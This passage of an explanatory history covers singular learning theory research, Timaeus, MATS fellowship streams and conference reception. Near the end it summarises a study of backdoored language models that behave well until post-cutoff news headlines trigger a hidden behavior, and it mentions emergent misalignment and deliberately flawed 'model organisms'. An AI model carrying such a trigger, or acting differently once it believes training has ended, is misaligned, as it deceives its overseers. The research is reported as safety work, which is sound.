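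These stages were gradual. The regression model took 39,000 steps to complete its second stage and 194,000 to complete its fourth. Timaeus wrote in its February 2024 progress report that the transitions it had found were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", so it had started calling them developmental stages, as developmental biologists do.

Timaeus still described the transitions as consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense. That is plausible for the stages in which the LLC rose, but the LLC fell in three others. Those three don't meet the test the group had proposed the previous autumn, which requires the LLC to rise. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that existing theories of neural network development don't account for such stages and left a full explanation as an open problem. They also did not establish that changes in the LLC cause the changes in structure,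 and left this to future work. A later version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

How far this confirmed the 2023 agenda depends on the version of the hypothesis. The agenda had listed four ways it could fail, one of which was that most structure would build up gradually, with few real transitions. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the group's summary for alignment readers, declared developmental interpretability viable, and Timaeus now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages. This claim is weaker than the original because a stage can itself be gradual. The evidence came from two small models, each with a final stage that nobody could explain. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reused the language model's five stages and still listed the main changes in the fifth as undetermined.

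The new term also addressed a complaint about the old one. A reader of Timaeus's founding notice had wished that people who wrote "phase transition" would say whether they meant more than an S-shaped loss curve. Such a curve shows only how the loss changed, and a claim about the mechanism needs further evidence. The objection was fair, since the 2023 agenda had moved easily between the two meanings. A stage boundary, however, has a definition that anyone can apply to an LLC curve. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still uses "phase transitions" for jumps in the estimated LLC.

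### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalize, attended the 2023 summit. Almost six months later, Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain generalization at all.

Skalse compared a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, to a polynomial with as many free coefficients, fitted to as many points. The network does well on new images, but the polynomial should by default do very badly on new points. (A commenter pointed out that some polynomial fits also improve as terms are added beyond the number needed for a perfect fit.) Both models can express far more bad solutions than good ones, so something must lead the network toward the good ones. SLT seems to explain this, since solutions with a low LLC come to dominate the posterior and a low LLC means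 a simple solution.

Skalse objected to the last step. The LLC measures how precisely the parameters of a particular model must be set. That need not match simplicity in the ordinary sense, which mathematicians often express as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Skalse described an overparameterized polynomial model that satisfies SLT's assumptions and argued that it is biased toward complicated functions.

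Murfet replied that he wasn't sure the polynomial behaved as described, but he agreed that such models exist. In an appendix written partly in response to Skalse, Lau and colleagues built a cleaner one. It has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is very simple, such as returning the input unchanged, and f₂ is a table of random answers. At w = 1 the model computes f₁. If the data come from f₁, the loss rises like the square of the distance from w = 1, so the LLC is 1/2. At w = 0 the model computes the random table. Small values of w barely change the output, so if the data come from f₂ the loss rises like w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. By SLT's measure the random table is the simpler of the two. Lau and colleagues thought the example contrived, because parameters in a real network act more like the code of a program than like a dial between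 two ready-made functions. They conceded, however, that a bias toward a low LLC cannot by itself explain why neural networks find simple functions.

In the comments, Murfet divided the puzzle into two problems. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalize well at all, given that classical theory counts every parameter against it. He thought SLT came close to solving this, subject to several technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular, among all models of this kind, generalize well on real data. He agreed that SLT was far from solving that. For a Bayesian learner it does narrow the problem, because the expected error is roughly

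L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the lowest achievable loss, λ is the learning coefficient and ν is a second quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why all three are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse answered that Murfet had stated the criticism better than Skalse could have done, and accepted that the formula was a real step. But Skalse still thought another approach was closer to a solution.

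That approach starts from how parameters correspond to functions. Skalse argued that vastly more of a neural network's parameter settings give simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. A commenter objected that this doesn't single out neural networks either, because any model with a short description, including polynomials, must give little weight to very complicated functions. The argument doesn't explain why neural networks give so much weight to the useful simple functions.

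Other replies tried to supply the link Skalse had found missing between a low LLC and simplicity. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch one neuron off, which leaves some of that neuron's weights free to vary and lowers the LLC. Data that required all four neurons would leave no such freedom. A Bayesian learner would therefore favor functions that a smaller network can express. This argument uses a specific property of neural networks, as Skalse had demanded. But it explains good generalization only if the processes that generate real data also resemble small networks, an assumption about the world that no theorem in SLT can establish.

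Skalse also objected to SLT's reliance on infinite data, since classical theory already explains why models generalize when they have plenty of data. Murfet called this an empirical question and pointed to the polygon experiments, where the formula worked with a few hundred samples. He left open whether it would work for language models. The formula becomes accurate for any network with enough data, but a very large network could need more than any real dataset contains.

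By the end, Skalse and Murfet disagreed much less than the post's title suggests. Skalse thought a low LLC is almost certainly associated with simplicity in real neural networks, and expected SLT to be useful for studying sudden changes in training. Murfet accepted that the group's introductory posts had encouraged readers to think SLT solved the second problem. He had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed it, and said the messaging did the research a disservice to the extent that it misled people. He now saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training, and expected it to help explain generalization only later, if at all. This was a large concession because the program's safety argument rests on generalization.

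### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A common objection to SLT is that it describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. Skalse didn't share this objection, arguing that the two give similar results in experiments. Murfet thought they probably differ more than Skalse believed. Another participant agreed with Murfet, citing the networks that memorize modular addition.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical foundations for alignment, made the point more precisely in a review of the developmental interpretability agenda. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in the field because it tackled deep learning directly and combined a powerful theory with experiments. But exact Bayesian inference on a large network requires too much computation for any computer, so SLT describes a learner that nobody can build. Kosoy wanted the theory extended to SGD or another practical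 procedure, such as a sampler that approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Perhaps another geometric quantity governs how long such a sampler has to run, just as the LLC governs how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

The other piece she thought was missing was an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models, which was Murfet's second problem. If researchers found both pieces, she thought, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning. She also doubted that phase transitions deserved their central place in the agenda, and would have given more weight to generalization, on which the safety of any alignment method depends.

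Later work has answered some of these objections but not others. By February 2024 the group no longer put phase transitions at the center, at least in name. On gradient descent, the polygon experiments showed that SGD and the posterior can share the same solutions, but the transformer experiments then produced three stages that don't fit the simple Bayesian account. When Cullen and colleagues applied SLT to grokking in 2026, they still had to treat the timing of the change as a separate problem, and nobody has proved the theorem that Kosoy wanted.

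This gap matters less when the LLC is used as a measurement. The LLC is a property of the loss around a given solution, so a researcher can estimate it at whatever solution SGD reaches. Researchers rely on the Bayesian assumption when they use the estimate to explain why training went one way rather than another, or to predict what it will do next.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Methods have changed since the experiments of 2023 and 2024, and estimating the LLC is now routine, though it still takes care. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks with between 100,000 and 100 million parameters. Samplers that adjust the step size separately for each parameter generally did best, though less clearly in the smallest networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the standard method is still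 not guaranteed to converge, and that it can be hard to tell whether it has converged when the true value is unknown.

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can also depend heavily on the sampler's settings. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings tuned for one small network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 on another, which became 116.7 ± 2.2 after retuning. For a single unused neuron, no settings worked and the estimate came out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The reliability of published comparisons between networks therefore depends on how well the sampler was tuned.

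The LLC also gives only one number for a whole network. Researchers first refined it by estimating it separately for parts of the network and kinds of data. Since 2025 their main tool has been the susceptibility, which they estimate with the same kind of noisy sampling near the trained parameters. They choose a quantity to observe, such as one tied to a single component of the network, and calculate how its average would change if the data shifted slightly toward a particular kind of text. Repeating this for many components and kinds of text gives a table that relates the network's internal structure to its data.

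*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied this method to public Pythia language models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest has more than 450 times as many parameters as the language model of 2024. For the smallest, the researchers drew 100 samples in each of four runs, with 55 steps between samples, for a total of about 22,000 steps. The largest models took up to five days on 40 high-end processors. A funded laboratory could easily run such experiments, although these models are still much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* continued this work at a similar scale, with support from American government science agencies, Amazon and Google.

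*Patterning* (January 2026) starts with a desired structure and looks for the data that would produce it. This reverses interpretability, which starts with a trained network and looks for the structure that the data produced. If researchers know how each structure responds to each small shift in the data, they can solve for a combination of shifts that should give the change they want.

One test used transformers that classify strings of brackets. A network can solve the task by checking that every bracket closes in the right order, or by counting whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both methods get every training example right, so researchers can't tell from the loss which one a network has learned. The methods give different answers for a string such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order. This is a small version of the problem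 that led safety researchers to SLT. In several settings, including this one, adjusting the training data according to the susceptibilities changed the resulting structures in predictable ways. The underlying equation holds only for very small changes in the data, so researchers still have to retrain a network to see whether a larger change has the effect they want.

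## 2024 to 2026: training-dynamics streams at MATS and the laboratories

Fellowships were a quick way to train people to use the methods that Timaeus and the Melbourne group developed. Hoogland had entered the field as a MATS scholar. According to MATS, he returned a year later as one of 16 new mentors for the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows. Murfet joined him as a mentor.

### From application to extension

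MATS chooses the mentors for each cohort first. Each mentor or team of mentors then leads a stream with its own research agenda and selects the fellows for it. In winter 2023–24 the program accepted 63 of 429 applicants, but the odds depended heavily on the stream. One mentor accepted a third of those who applied, and another accepted 2.6%.

By summer 2026 about 2,200 people were applying for about 120 places, and MATS introduced a central review before the mentors saw anyone. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models also graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, this produced a score:

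score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

About 600 people with the highest scores could then apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them.

The weights matter for a field that hopes to recruit mathematicians and physicists. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical execution score, and so only 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 when an applicant's experience was distant from the chosen streams, which could lower the total by up to 20% of the maximum. A newcomer from another science could therefore lose almost three times as many points to this penalty as a perfect mathematics score would add. The penalty may have been smaller for people who chose mathematical streams. It was also part of the empirical track's scoring, while MATS listed the singular learning theory (SLT) stream on its theory track in 2026.

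Mentors still have a large influence on who is selected. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, they interview applicants, set work tests and rank the people they want, and MATS then matches these rankings with the applicants' own.

The most recent program, the MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship, ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. It offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend for the next cohort is higher, at $19,200 for twelve weeks.

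According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. Midway through the program, fellows submit a research plan. In winter 2023–24, the plan had to name a risk from AI, explain how the research could reduce it and lay out a project, and former fellows graded the plans. Fellows present their work at a symposium at the end of the program.

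Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts roughly 80% of applicants got one. Most fellows in the four-month 2024 extension told MATS that they had only just built up momentum when the ten-week main program ended. Many thought it was during the extension that they produced work other people could read and judge.

### The developmental interpretability and Timaeus streams

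MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* advertised Hoogland and Murfet's stream as work on the 2023 agenda, which focused on phase transitions. It listed algebraic geometry, statistical physics, programming language theory, developmental biology and neuroscience among the natural backgrounds, but required neither these nor knowledge of SLT. The mentors gave priority to software developers who could quickly get experiments running on their own.

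This preference is surprising for a program built on algebraic geometry, but it suited the work because the theory of the local learning coefficient (LLC) already existed and the group's first task was to train many small networks and measure them.

Applicants spent ten hours on a small open problem and wrote up what they found. They did not have to solve it, and they could copy freely from example code. Fellows then worked remotely with the mentors, meeting Murfet once a week as a group and Hoogland more often, one on one.

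Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, and the stream's requirements changed. The earlier stream had been open to programmers with no research record. The new one, described in MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, required all applicants to have research experience, by default publications, though these could be in another field. Those who wanted to run experiments also needed engineering skills at the level of ARENA, a machine-learning course for future safety researchers. Most fellows would join a team of three to five people and choose from projects that the mentors suggested.

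The topics had spread well beyond phase transitions. Fellows could still study how structure forms during training, but they could also look for the structures responsible for a model's generalization, try to erase particular knowledge from a network, or design data that draws out harmful outputs. One proposed project concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. The mentors asked whether fellows could predict what fraction of harmful code would cause this. Such a prediction would be a forecast about generalization, whereas the 2024 work on developmental stages explained training runs that had already finished.

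These streams have always been a small part of MATS. In winter 2023–24, interpretability of all kinds accounted for 52% of the fellows' presentations, and the organizers planned to reduce that share. Training dynamics did not get its own track as the program grew. The tracks for summer 2025 covered oversight, dangerous capabilities, interpretability, governance, the study of agents, and security.

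The same page listed 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026. Four of them (Murfet, Hoogland, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers) worked on SLT or a related theory of what networks learn from data. A broader definition of the subject would add a few more, but most mentors worked on other problems.

### Bayesian influence functions

The Timaeus stream asked fellows to work with the LLC, susceptibilities and the Bayesian influence function, which estimates how much each training example affects what a model does with another example.

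The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain the model with that example removed or given more weight, but doing this for every example would take too much compute. Statisticians have long used a shortcut, the classical influence function, which calculates the effect of a very small change in weight. It requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in each direction. A loss of w² has curvature 2 at its minimum, which can be inverted, but w⁴ has curvature zero there, so the calculation would divide by zero. Neural networks have many such flat directions, so in practice researchers adjust the matrix and approximate its inverse.

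Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoided the inversion. They used the same kind of noisy sampling around the trained parameters as LLC estimation, and recorded the losses on many examples at each sampled setting. The influence of example i on example j is then

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the two losses and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together.

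Suppose four sampled settings give losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 on the first example, and 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 on the second. The covariance is the average product of their distances from their own means, here 0.025, so the influence is −0.025. Giving the first example 10% more weight in training should therefore lower the expected loss on the second by about 0.0025. (Real estimates need far more than four samples.)

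In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to their spellings. Kreer and colleagues also retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checked how well each method had predicted the resulting losses. The new method did about as well as the best existing approximation of classical influence functions, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones.

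The evidence is weaker for language models, which matter more for safety. In a retraining test on a model with 14 million parameters, the new method did worse than the existing one, which Kreer and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of sampling. The new method ran about a hundred times faster on the largest models they tried, but they did not compare accuracy there because retraining would have required too much computation.

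MATS was only partly responsible for research of this kind. Philipp Kreer, who led the experiments, acknowledged support from the Pivotal Fellowship. Wilson Wu, who carried out the first retraining experiments, had been a MATS fellow in summer 2024, but his project there was on networks that learn the multiplication tables of finite groups. Hoogland also supervised *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), whose main funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ERA fellowship.

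### From fellow to mentor

MATS lists 19 papers under its winter 2023–24 cohort, though the list may be incomplete. None is by Hoogland or Murfet, so the list gives no direct evidence of what their first stream produced. Several of the papers do, however, deal with how training shapes a network.

One of them applied SLT to mechanistic interpretability. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Cindy Wu, a fellow, worked with Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel and others on parameters that do not contribute to a network's computation and so obscure its structure. For example, if two neurons always have the same output, the next layer can weight them 3 and 1 or 2 and 2 with identical results, so a researcher can learn little from the individual weights. The team identified three sources of this freedom and proposed a way of describing the network that removes two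 of them. They found some evidence that the parts of the network interact less in the new description, which would make the network easier to interpret.

Paul Riechers was a fellow in the same cohort. With Shai, Gietelink Oldenziel and two others, he wrote *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, which studies how the structure of training data reappears inside a network. For example, a machine might have three hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols cannot know the state, but can assign a probability to each state, such as 70%, 20% and 10%. The three probabilities add up to 100%, so any such belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and for some machines the reachable points form a fractal.

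The researchers trained transformers to predict the next symbol from machines of this kind, and found the predicted figure in the networks' internal activations, even when it was a fractal. The activations held information about the whole future of the sequence, although the networks were trained only to predict the next symbol. This supports the first step of the safety argument for deep learning science, that the data determine which structures form. However, the data came from small artificial sources whose hidden states the researchers knew, and the result concerns trained networks more than the course of training.

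Riechers went on to found the research organization Simplex, according to MATS's *Paul Reichers* (the page misspells his name), and he and Shai later became MATS mentors. Mateusz Piotrowski continued the work under Shai's supervision in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). An ideal observer updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism draws on many earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski discovered a restricted form of updating that attention can perform, and with Shai and Riechers found that the networks behaved as the theory predicted. The acknowledgments credit MATS, among others, and say that Open Philanthropy's support for Piotrowski during the extension helped make the project possible.

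As a fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort, Alex Cloud helped develop gradient routing, a training method that controls where in a network an ability forms. Ordinary training lets every example change every parameter, but gradient routing lets researchers choose which parameters each kind of example may change. If all the examples of a dangerous skill affect only one region, deleting that region should remove the skill. The method worked even when the researchers labeled only some of the relevant data.

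Gradient routing is a way to intervene while structure is forming, which is one of the main aims of the developmental interpretability agenda, but it needs no theory of phase transitions. By winter 2026, Cloud was also listed as a mentor.

### What MATS's evaluations can show

Careers like these are encouraging, but successful fellows are the easiest to find. MATS has tried to measure outcomes across whole cohorts, mostly by asking former participants.

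At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, mentors assessed 56 fellows, whom they had chosen themselves, and predicted that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. Thirty-six fellows continued into the extension. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 people and reported that about 75% had published in some form, including blog posts and code. It also reported that 57% had conference or other peer-reviewed papers, but described this figure in one place as a share of all the fellows and in another as a share of those who had published. If the second description is correct, the share of all the fellows would be about 43%.

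A broader 2024 survey of alumni, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. Of the respondents, 78% thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though this figure combines two quite different degrees of confidence.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni again. It received 123 responses and could analyze 106 of them by cohort. The percentages it published correspond to these numbers of people:

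| Latest cohort, including its extension | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 106 | 68 | 35 |

About two-thirds had published, and a third had a paper at a top conference. The numbers for summer 2025 are low, as expected, because those fellows had had little time to finish anything. The response rate is a bigger problem. Only ten of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort answered, and seven of them had a paper at a top conference. That is 70% of those who answered but 11% of the cohort, and the true share could be anywhere between these figures or higher. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and advised treating the results as an upper bound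 on its impact.

Even a complete survey would not show what the same people would have done without the program. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Thomas-Walters rated MATS among the most transparent, but also noted that 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

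Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the program. MATS's new central scores would make such a study easier, although in 2026 the cutoff on the empirical track determined only which applicants advanced to the mentors. Even a whole cohort may be too small for this method, and a single stream is too small, since only a handful of fellows study SLT in a given year.

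Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and was one of the first funders of Timaeus, answered that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that some of them would have got there anyway. He quoted Hoogland's estimate that something like the developmental interpretability agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but that the program had "probably accelerated it by more than a year". This is the most specific estimate of MATS's effect on this line of research, but it is one person's judgment about his own career.

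The audit also raised the possibility that a fellow who gets a job merely takes it from someone equally good. This may be less of a worry for SLT than for more popular subjects, since few people have both the mathematics and the practical skills it requires. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete safety research fellowships in 2026, and that the shortage was of senior mentors. On that view, the most valuable result of the early streams may be the fellows who became mentors.

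### Fellowships at the laboratories

AI companies supply mentors to MATS and run their own programs. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentored in the autumn 2026 cohort. Anthropic also runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, one of the 17 programs in the audit, none of which had published a comparison group.

Anthropic's mentors run a joint stream within MATS, and applicants apply to all of them at once. According to MATS, the mentors open the program by pitching projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out ideas before they state their preferences. In the second week they receive a project and a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions. Many get further funding to finish the work, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Some later take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the research nonprofit Redwood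 Research.

This stream's description mentions ways of supervising and restraining AI systems, the study of models' internal workings, security, model welfare and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The stream is not devoted to training dynamics, but research on model organisms often concerns generalization, because researchers examine whether the flaw survives further training and appears in new situations. They usually do this without a theory of how the flaw forms.

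*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, which MATS lists under its summer 2024 cohort, is an example of this approach. Fellows Sara Price and Arjun Panickssery wrote it with Samuel Bowman and Asa Cooper Stickland. They considered a model that behaves well until it recognizes that training is over, perhaps by noticing news from after its training data ends. They found that language models could tell events before that point from later ones, and that a simple classifier could make this distinction from a model's activations with 90% accuracy.

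They then trained models to switch to a hidden behavior when they saw headlines from after the cutoff. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior was effective at removing the hidden behavior, but it worked poorly on models with simpler triggers. The contrast was weaker in the larger model they tested, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy. Price now works at Anthropic, and Kidd named her as an example of someone whose job there depended on MATS.

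## 2023 to 2026: conference workshops and the reception by mainstream researchers

Fellowships mostly brought in people who already cared about AI safety. The researchers applying singular learning theory (SLT) to neural networks also needed the judgment of theorists with no stake in alignment, which they could get at workshops at the large machine-learning conferences.

A good reception among mainstream researchers could mean that reviewers accept the group's papers, that other researchers start using its methods, or that theorists come to agree that making AI safe requires a science of how networks learn. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a theorist might use one of the group's measurements for years without worrying about deceptive AI.

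### HiLD's four editions

The High-dimensional Learning Dynamics workshop (HiLD) comes closest to the group's subject. It has met every year since 2023 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICML's *HiLD* lists six organizers for the first edition, held in Honolulu on 28 July 2023: Courtney Paquette, Zhenyu Liao, Mihai Nica, Elliot Paquette, Andrew Saxe and Rene Vidal. The developmental interpretability agenda had appeared sixteen days earlier, but the two projects shared little beyond a focus on training.

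HiLD (2023), a call for papers, concerned the mathematics of very large systems, where ordinary geometric intuition fails. Two random directions on a sheet of paper can form any angle, but in a space with a million dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.001. Random matrix theory describes similar regularities in large tables of random numbers. Stochastic differential equations replace the separate noisy steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a continuous noisy path, which is often easier to analyze. The organizers wanted specialists in these tools to meet machine-learning researchers because the two groups often did not interact. The call did not mention safety, and its topics mostly concerned the loss and the optimizer rather than the structures that form inside a network.

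The 2024 theme, the emergence of structure and reasoning, was much closer to the group's work. HiLD (2024) argued that researchers now understood enough about finished models to study how they had developed. It called for papers on how circuits (sets of components that together carry out an identifiable task) emerge, on phase transitions, on competition between structures, and on how the geometry of the loss affects generalization. Almost any of the group's papers would have fitted. The organizers expected the research to improve optimizers, architectures, interpretation and evaluation, but again did not mention safety.

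The organizing team had changed too. ICML's *High-dimensional Learning Dynamics Workshop* lists sixteen organizers, and only Courtney Paquette had organized the first edition. They included theorists such as Andrea Montanari and Cengiz Pehlevan, and researchers who study language models, such as Naomi Saphra. Saphra and Angelica Chen had co-authored a paper at the 2023 workshop, and Chen was one of six invited speakers in 2024. So at least some of the new interest in emergence came from people already attending HiLD, not from safety organizations.

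For 2025 the organizers kept the list of topics but chose a new theme, feature learning at scale. Features are the properties of the data that a network learns to represent internally, and the workshop focused on how large models develop and organize them (HiLD, 2025). The invited speakers included Yasaman Bahri of Google DeepMind, on linear structure in how models represent words, and Florent Krzakala of EPFL, on exact results for very large networks.

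The workshop grew from about 30 papers in 2023 to more than 80 posters in 2025. According to ICML, two of the 2025 posters came from Timaeus and its collaborators, one on Bayesian influence functions and one on related probes of a network's structure. Nobody from Timaeus gave a talk. Other posters addressed questions that interest safety researchers but had no connection to SLT. Two were about grokking, and another presented proofs about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. OpenAI researchers introduced that problem in 2023 as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

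The fourth edition of ICML's *High Dimensional Learning Dynamics* workshop, in Seoul on 10 July 2026, was about scaling laws. Its organizers, including Elliot Paquette and Inbar Seroussi, hoped to bring theorists together with the people who train the most advanced models. A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it, usually as a power law. If the exponent for data is 0.1, for instance, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much. Engineers measure these exponents by experiment, and the organizers wanted a theory that derives them from the data, the architecture and the optimizer.

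HiLD (2026) dropped circuits and emerging capabilities from its topics but kept feature learning and the geometry of the loss. (The call also banned papers written entirely by AI and required authors to disclose any AI assistance.) The 2026 theme was further from the safety argument, which starts from the observation that two networks can have the same loss and different internal structures. A scaling law predicts the loss, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Better theory here would also help companies train more capable models more cheaply, the risk the SLT group had worried about in 2023.

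### The 2024 award

The clearest sign of approval was a best paper award at the second edition. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by George Wang, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Jesse Hoogland, Liam Carroll, Susan Wei and Daniel Murfet, was one of three winners out of more than 50 accepted papers, according to ICML's *Best Paper Awards*. The winners were announced on 26 July. The paper was a short version of the work that used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide a language model's training into stages.

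Timaeus later mistakenly dated the award to HiLD 2025 in a review of its 2024 work. The review describes April 2025 as still to come, and the 2025 workshop accepted submissions until 21 May.

All three winning papers deal with the shape of the loss around a solution, which may help explain why the judges liked this one. In one of the other two, Behrooz Tahmasebi and colleagues studied sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward near a trained network. Many researchers think flatter solutions generalize better, and some training methods are designed to find them. But rescaling the weights can greatly change the usual measures of sharpness, even if the network still computes the same function.

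A model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is to return the input unchanged. Every pair with ab = 1 is perfect. If the loss is (ab − 1)², the greatest curvature at a perfect solution is

2(a² + b²)

For the loss (ab − 1)², sharpness measured by the trace of the Hessian is 4 when a and b are both 1, and about 200 when a is 10 and b is 0.1. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2 at both points, because the loss rises in one direction and stays at zero along the curve ab = 1. Tahmasebi and colleagues responded to such problems with a broad new class of sharpness measures, while the singular learning theory (SLT) group used the LLC, which rescaling does not change.

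Derek Lim and colleagues, the third winners, studied what these symmetries do in practice by building networks whose parameters can be changed in fewer ways without changing the function they compute. In ordinary networks, the straight line between two trained solutions often crosses a region of high loss unless researchers first rearrange one network's neurons to match the other's. In some of the modified networks, the line stayed at low loss without rearranging.

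Mathematicians and physicists who had never heard of developmental interpretability would therefore have recognized the question that Wang and colleagues were asking. HiLD required anonymous submissions, so in principle the reviewers did not know who had written the paper, though a long version with the authors' names had been public since February. The award is good evidence that specialists found the work interesting and sound enough to single out, but not evidence about the safety case, since the abstract mentions neither safety nor alignment. It is also only a workshop prize, for a paper of at most five pages that HiLD did not formally publish.

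### From preprints to publication

The main conferences and journals review papers more thoroughly than workshops do, and the group's work took longer to appear there. In spring 2025 two papers came out within about a week of each other. One, by Lau and colleagues, was on estimating the LLC and appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Timaeus noted that it combined two earlier papers, rewritten for clarity.

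The other was by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They estimated the LLC separately for each attention head, a component that lets a transformer use information from earlier in the text. In a small language model, these estimates showed how heads took on different roles during training and which kinds of text each came to specialize in. The researchers also used them to find a previously undescribed circuit. ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper. According to Timaeus it was a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers. ICLR's page lists it as a poster, but conferences usually show spotlight papers as posters too.

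The full version of the prize-winning study took the longest to be accepted. Hoogland and colleagues' first draft, from February 2024, was already marked "Under review", and Timaeus still described the paper that way about a year later. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted it in 2025. TMLR aims to decide within a few months, so at least one earlier venue probably rejected the paper, although Hoogland and colleagues may have withdrawn it instead.

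TMLR mainly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims, and gives novelty and importance less weight than the big conferences do. That standard suits this paper, which had strong measurements and an uncertain explanation. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the causal claim from the title before publishing it as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

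| Work | First public | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, estimating the LLC | August 2023 | AISTATS, May 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues, polygons in a toy model | October 2023 | Listed by a co-author as a preprint |
| Hoogland and colleagues, developmental stages | February 2024 | HiLD award for a short version, July 2024; TMLR, 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues, attention heads | 2024 | ICLR, April 2025 |
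| Kreer and colleagues, Bayesian influence functions | HiLD poster, 2025 | ICLR 2026 |

The study of polygons contains the most exact test of the theory, so it is surprising that Susan Wei, one of its authors, lists it on her website only as a preprint. Conferences may have rejected it, or the authors may have moved on to larger models without submitting it again.

Kreer and colleagues presented an early version of the influence function paper at HiLD in 2025, and ICLR accepted the full paper for 2026, which is how a workshop is supposed to work. Timaeus presented the same kind of technique to safety researchers as a necessary step toward alignment. Kreer and colleagues argued for the method on its technical merits, so ICLR's reviewers did not have to take a position on whether it was necessary for alignment.

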